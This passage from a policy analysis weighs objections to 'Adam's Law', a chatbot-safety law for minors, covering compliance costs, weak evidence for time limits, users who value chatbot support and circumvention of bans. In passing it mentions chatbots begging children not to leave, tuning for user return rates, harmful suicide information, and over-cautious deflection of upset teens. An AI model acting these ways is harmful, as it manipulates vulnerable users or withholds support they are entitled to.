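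This objection mostly doesn't apply to rules about how a company chooses its releases. If a company were banned from choosing versions by how often users return, it could still make a warm assistant, and users could still ask for one. Time limits are harder to defend for adults, and Adam's Law may impose them indirectly. The law requires operators to either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, so an adult may have to give up some privacy to use the assistant for a third hour.

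### Cost to small firms

Rules that impose fixed costs burden small companies most. A $250,000 audit would take 12.5% of a company's annual income if it earned $2 million, but only 0.05% if it earned $500 million. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules and may even welcome them. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law could be sincere and also benefit it commercially.

Under the law, one risk assessment can cover a group of comparable chatbots, and an assessment done under a similar law can count. National Law Review reports an exemption until 2032 for operators with revenue below $500 million, but the report's wording could mean that they are exempt from the audits themselves or only from submitting and publishing summaries of them. If the exemption covers the audits, most companion apps would avoid them, though a small app built around a romantic character may be riskier for a lonely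 teenager than ChatGPT. A threshold based on how many children use a service would reflect the risk better than one based on revenue.

### Thin evidence

The trials of dependence enrolled adults, lasted weeks and found small average effects. No trial shows that two hours a day is the right limit for a child, or that any daily limit would help. When Zhao and colleagues had adults give up AI assistants, the benefit didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used ChatGPT. Someone who doubts the harm can reasonably ask why a legislature should set a specific limit.

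The objection is much weaker against duties to investigate harm. A company that must assess risks and share data with researchers loses little if the harm turns out to be small, and the results would show whether stricter rules are worth having. For limits on conduct, the consequences of being wrong matter more than the strength of the evidence. If a chatbot stops begging a child not to leave and the begging was harmless, nobody has lost much. Opposing a companion bill on addictive social media features, TechNet and other industry groups argued that lawmakers should first enforce existing laws to strengthen parental controls, the Los Angeles Times reports. Those controls help children only if their parents use them.

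### People who want the company

Some users would lose something they value. In the Mental Health UK survey that Peart and colleagues cite, 66% of those who used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These self-reports don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The alternative is often a waiting list, though, and fewer than half of adults in England with symptoms of a common mental health condition were receiving medication or therapy in 2023.

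Bans on access treat all of these people alike, and some of them will get around the ban. Australia barred children under 16 from social media in 2025, and teenagers have been finding ways past it. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes California's four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16. Adam's Law mostly lets children keep using chatbots but restricts what the chatbots may do to keep them engaged.

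Even so, the line between permitted and prohibited support is hard to draw for a lonely 15-year-old. The chatbot may give her information about abuse or bullying, and must not discourage her from telling an adult about a danger to her health or safety. It also must not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. An operator worried about penalties could comply by having the chatbot change the subject whenever she is upset, which the law does not prohibit unless she is in danger.
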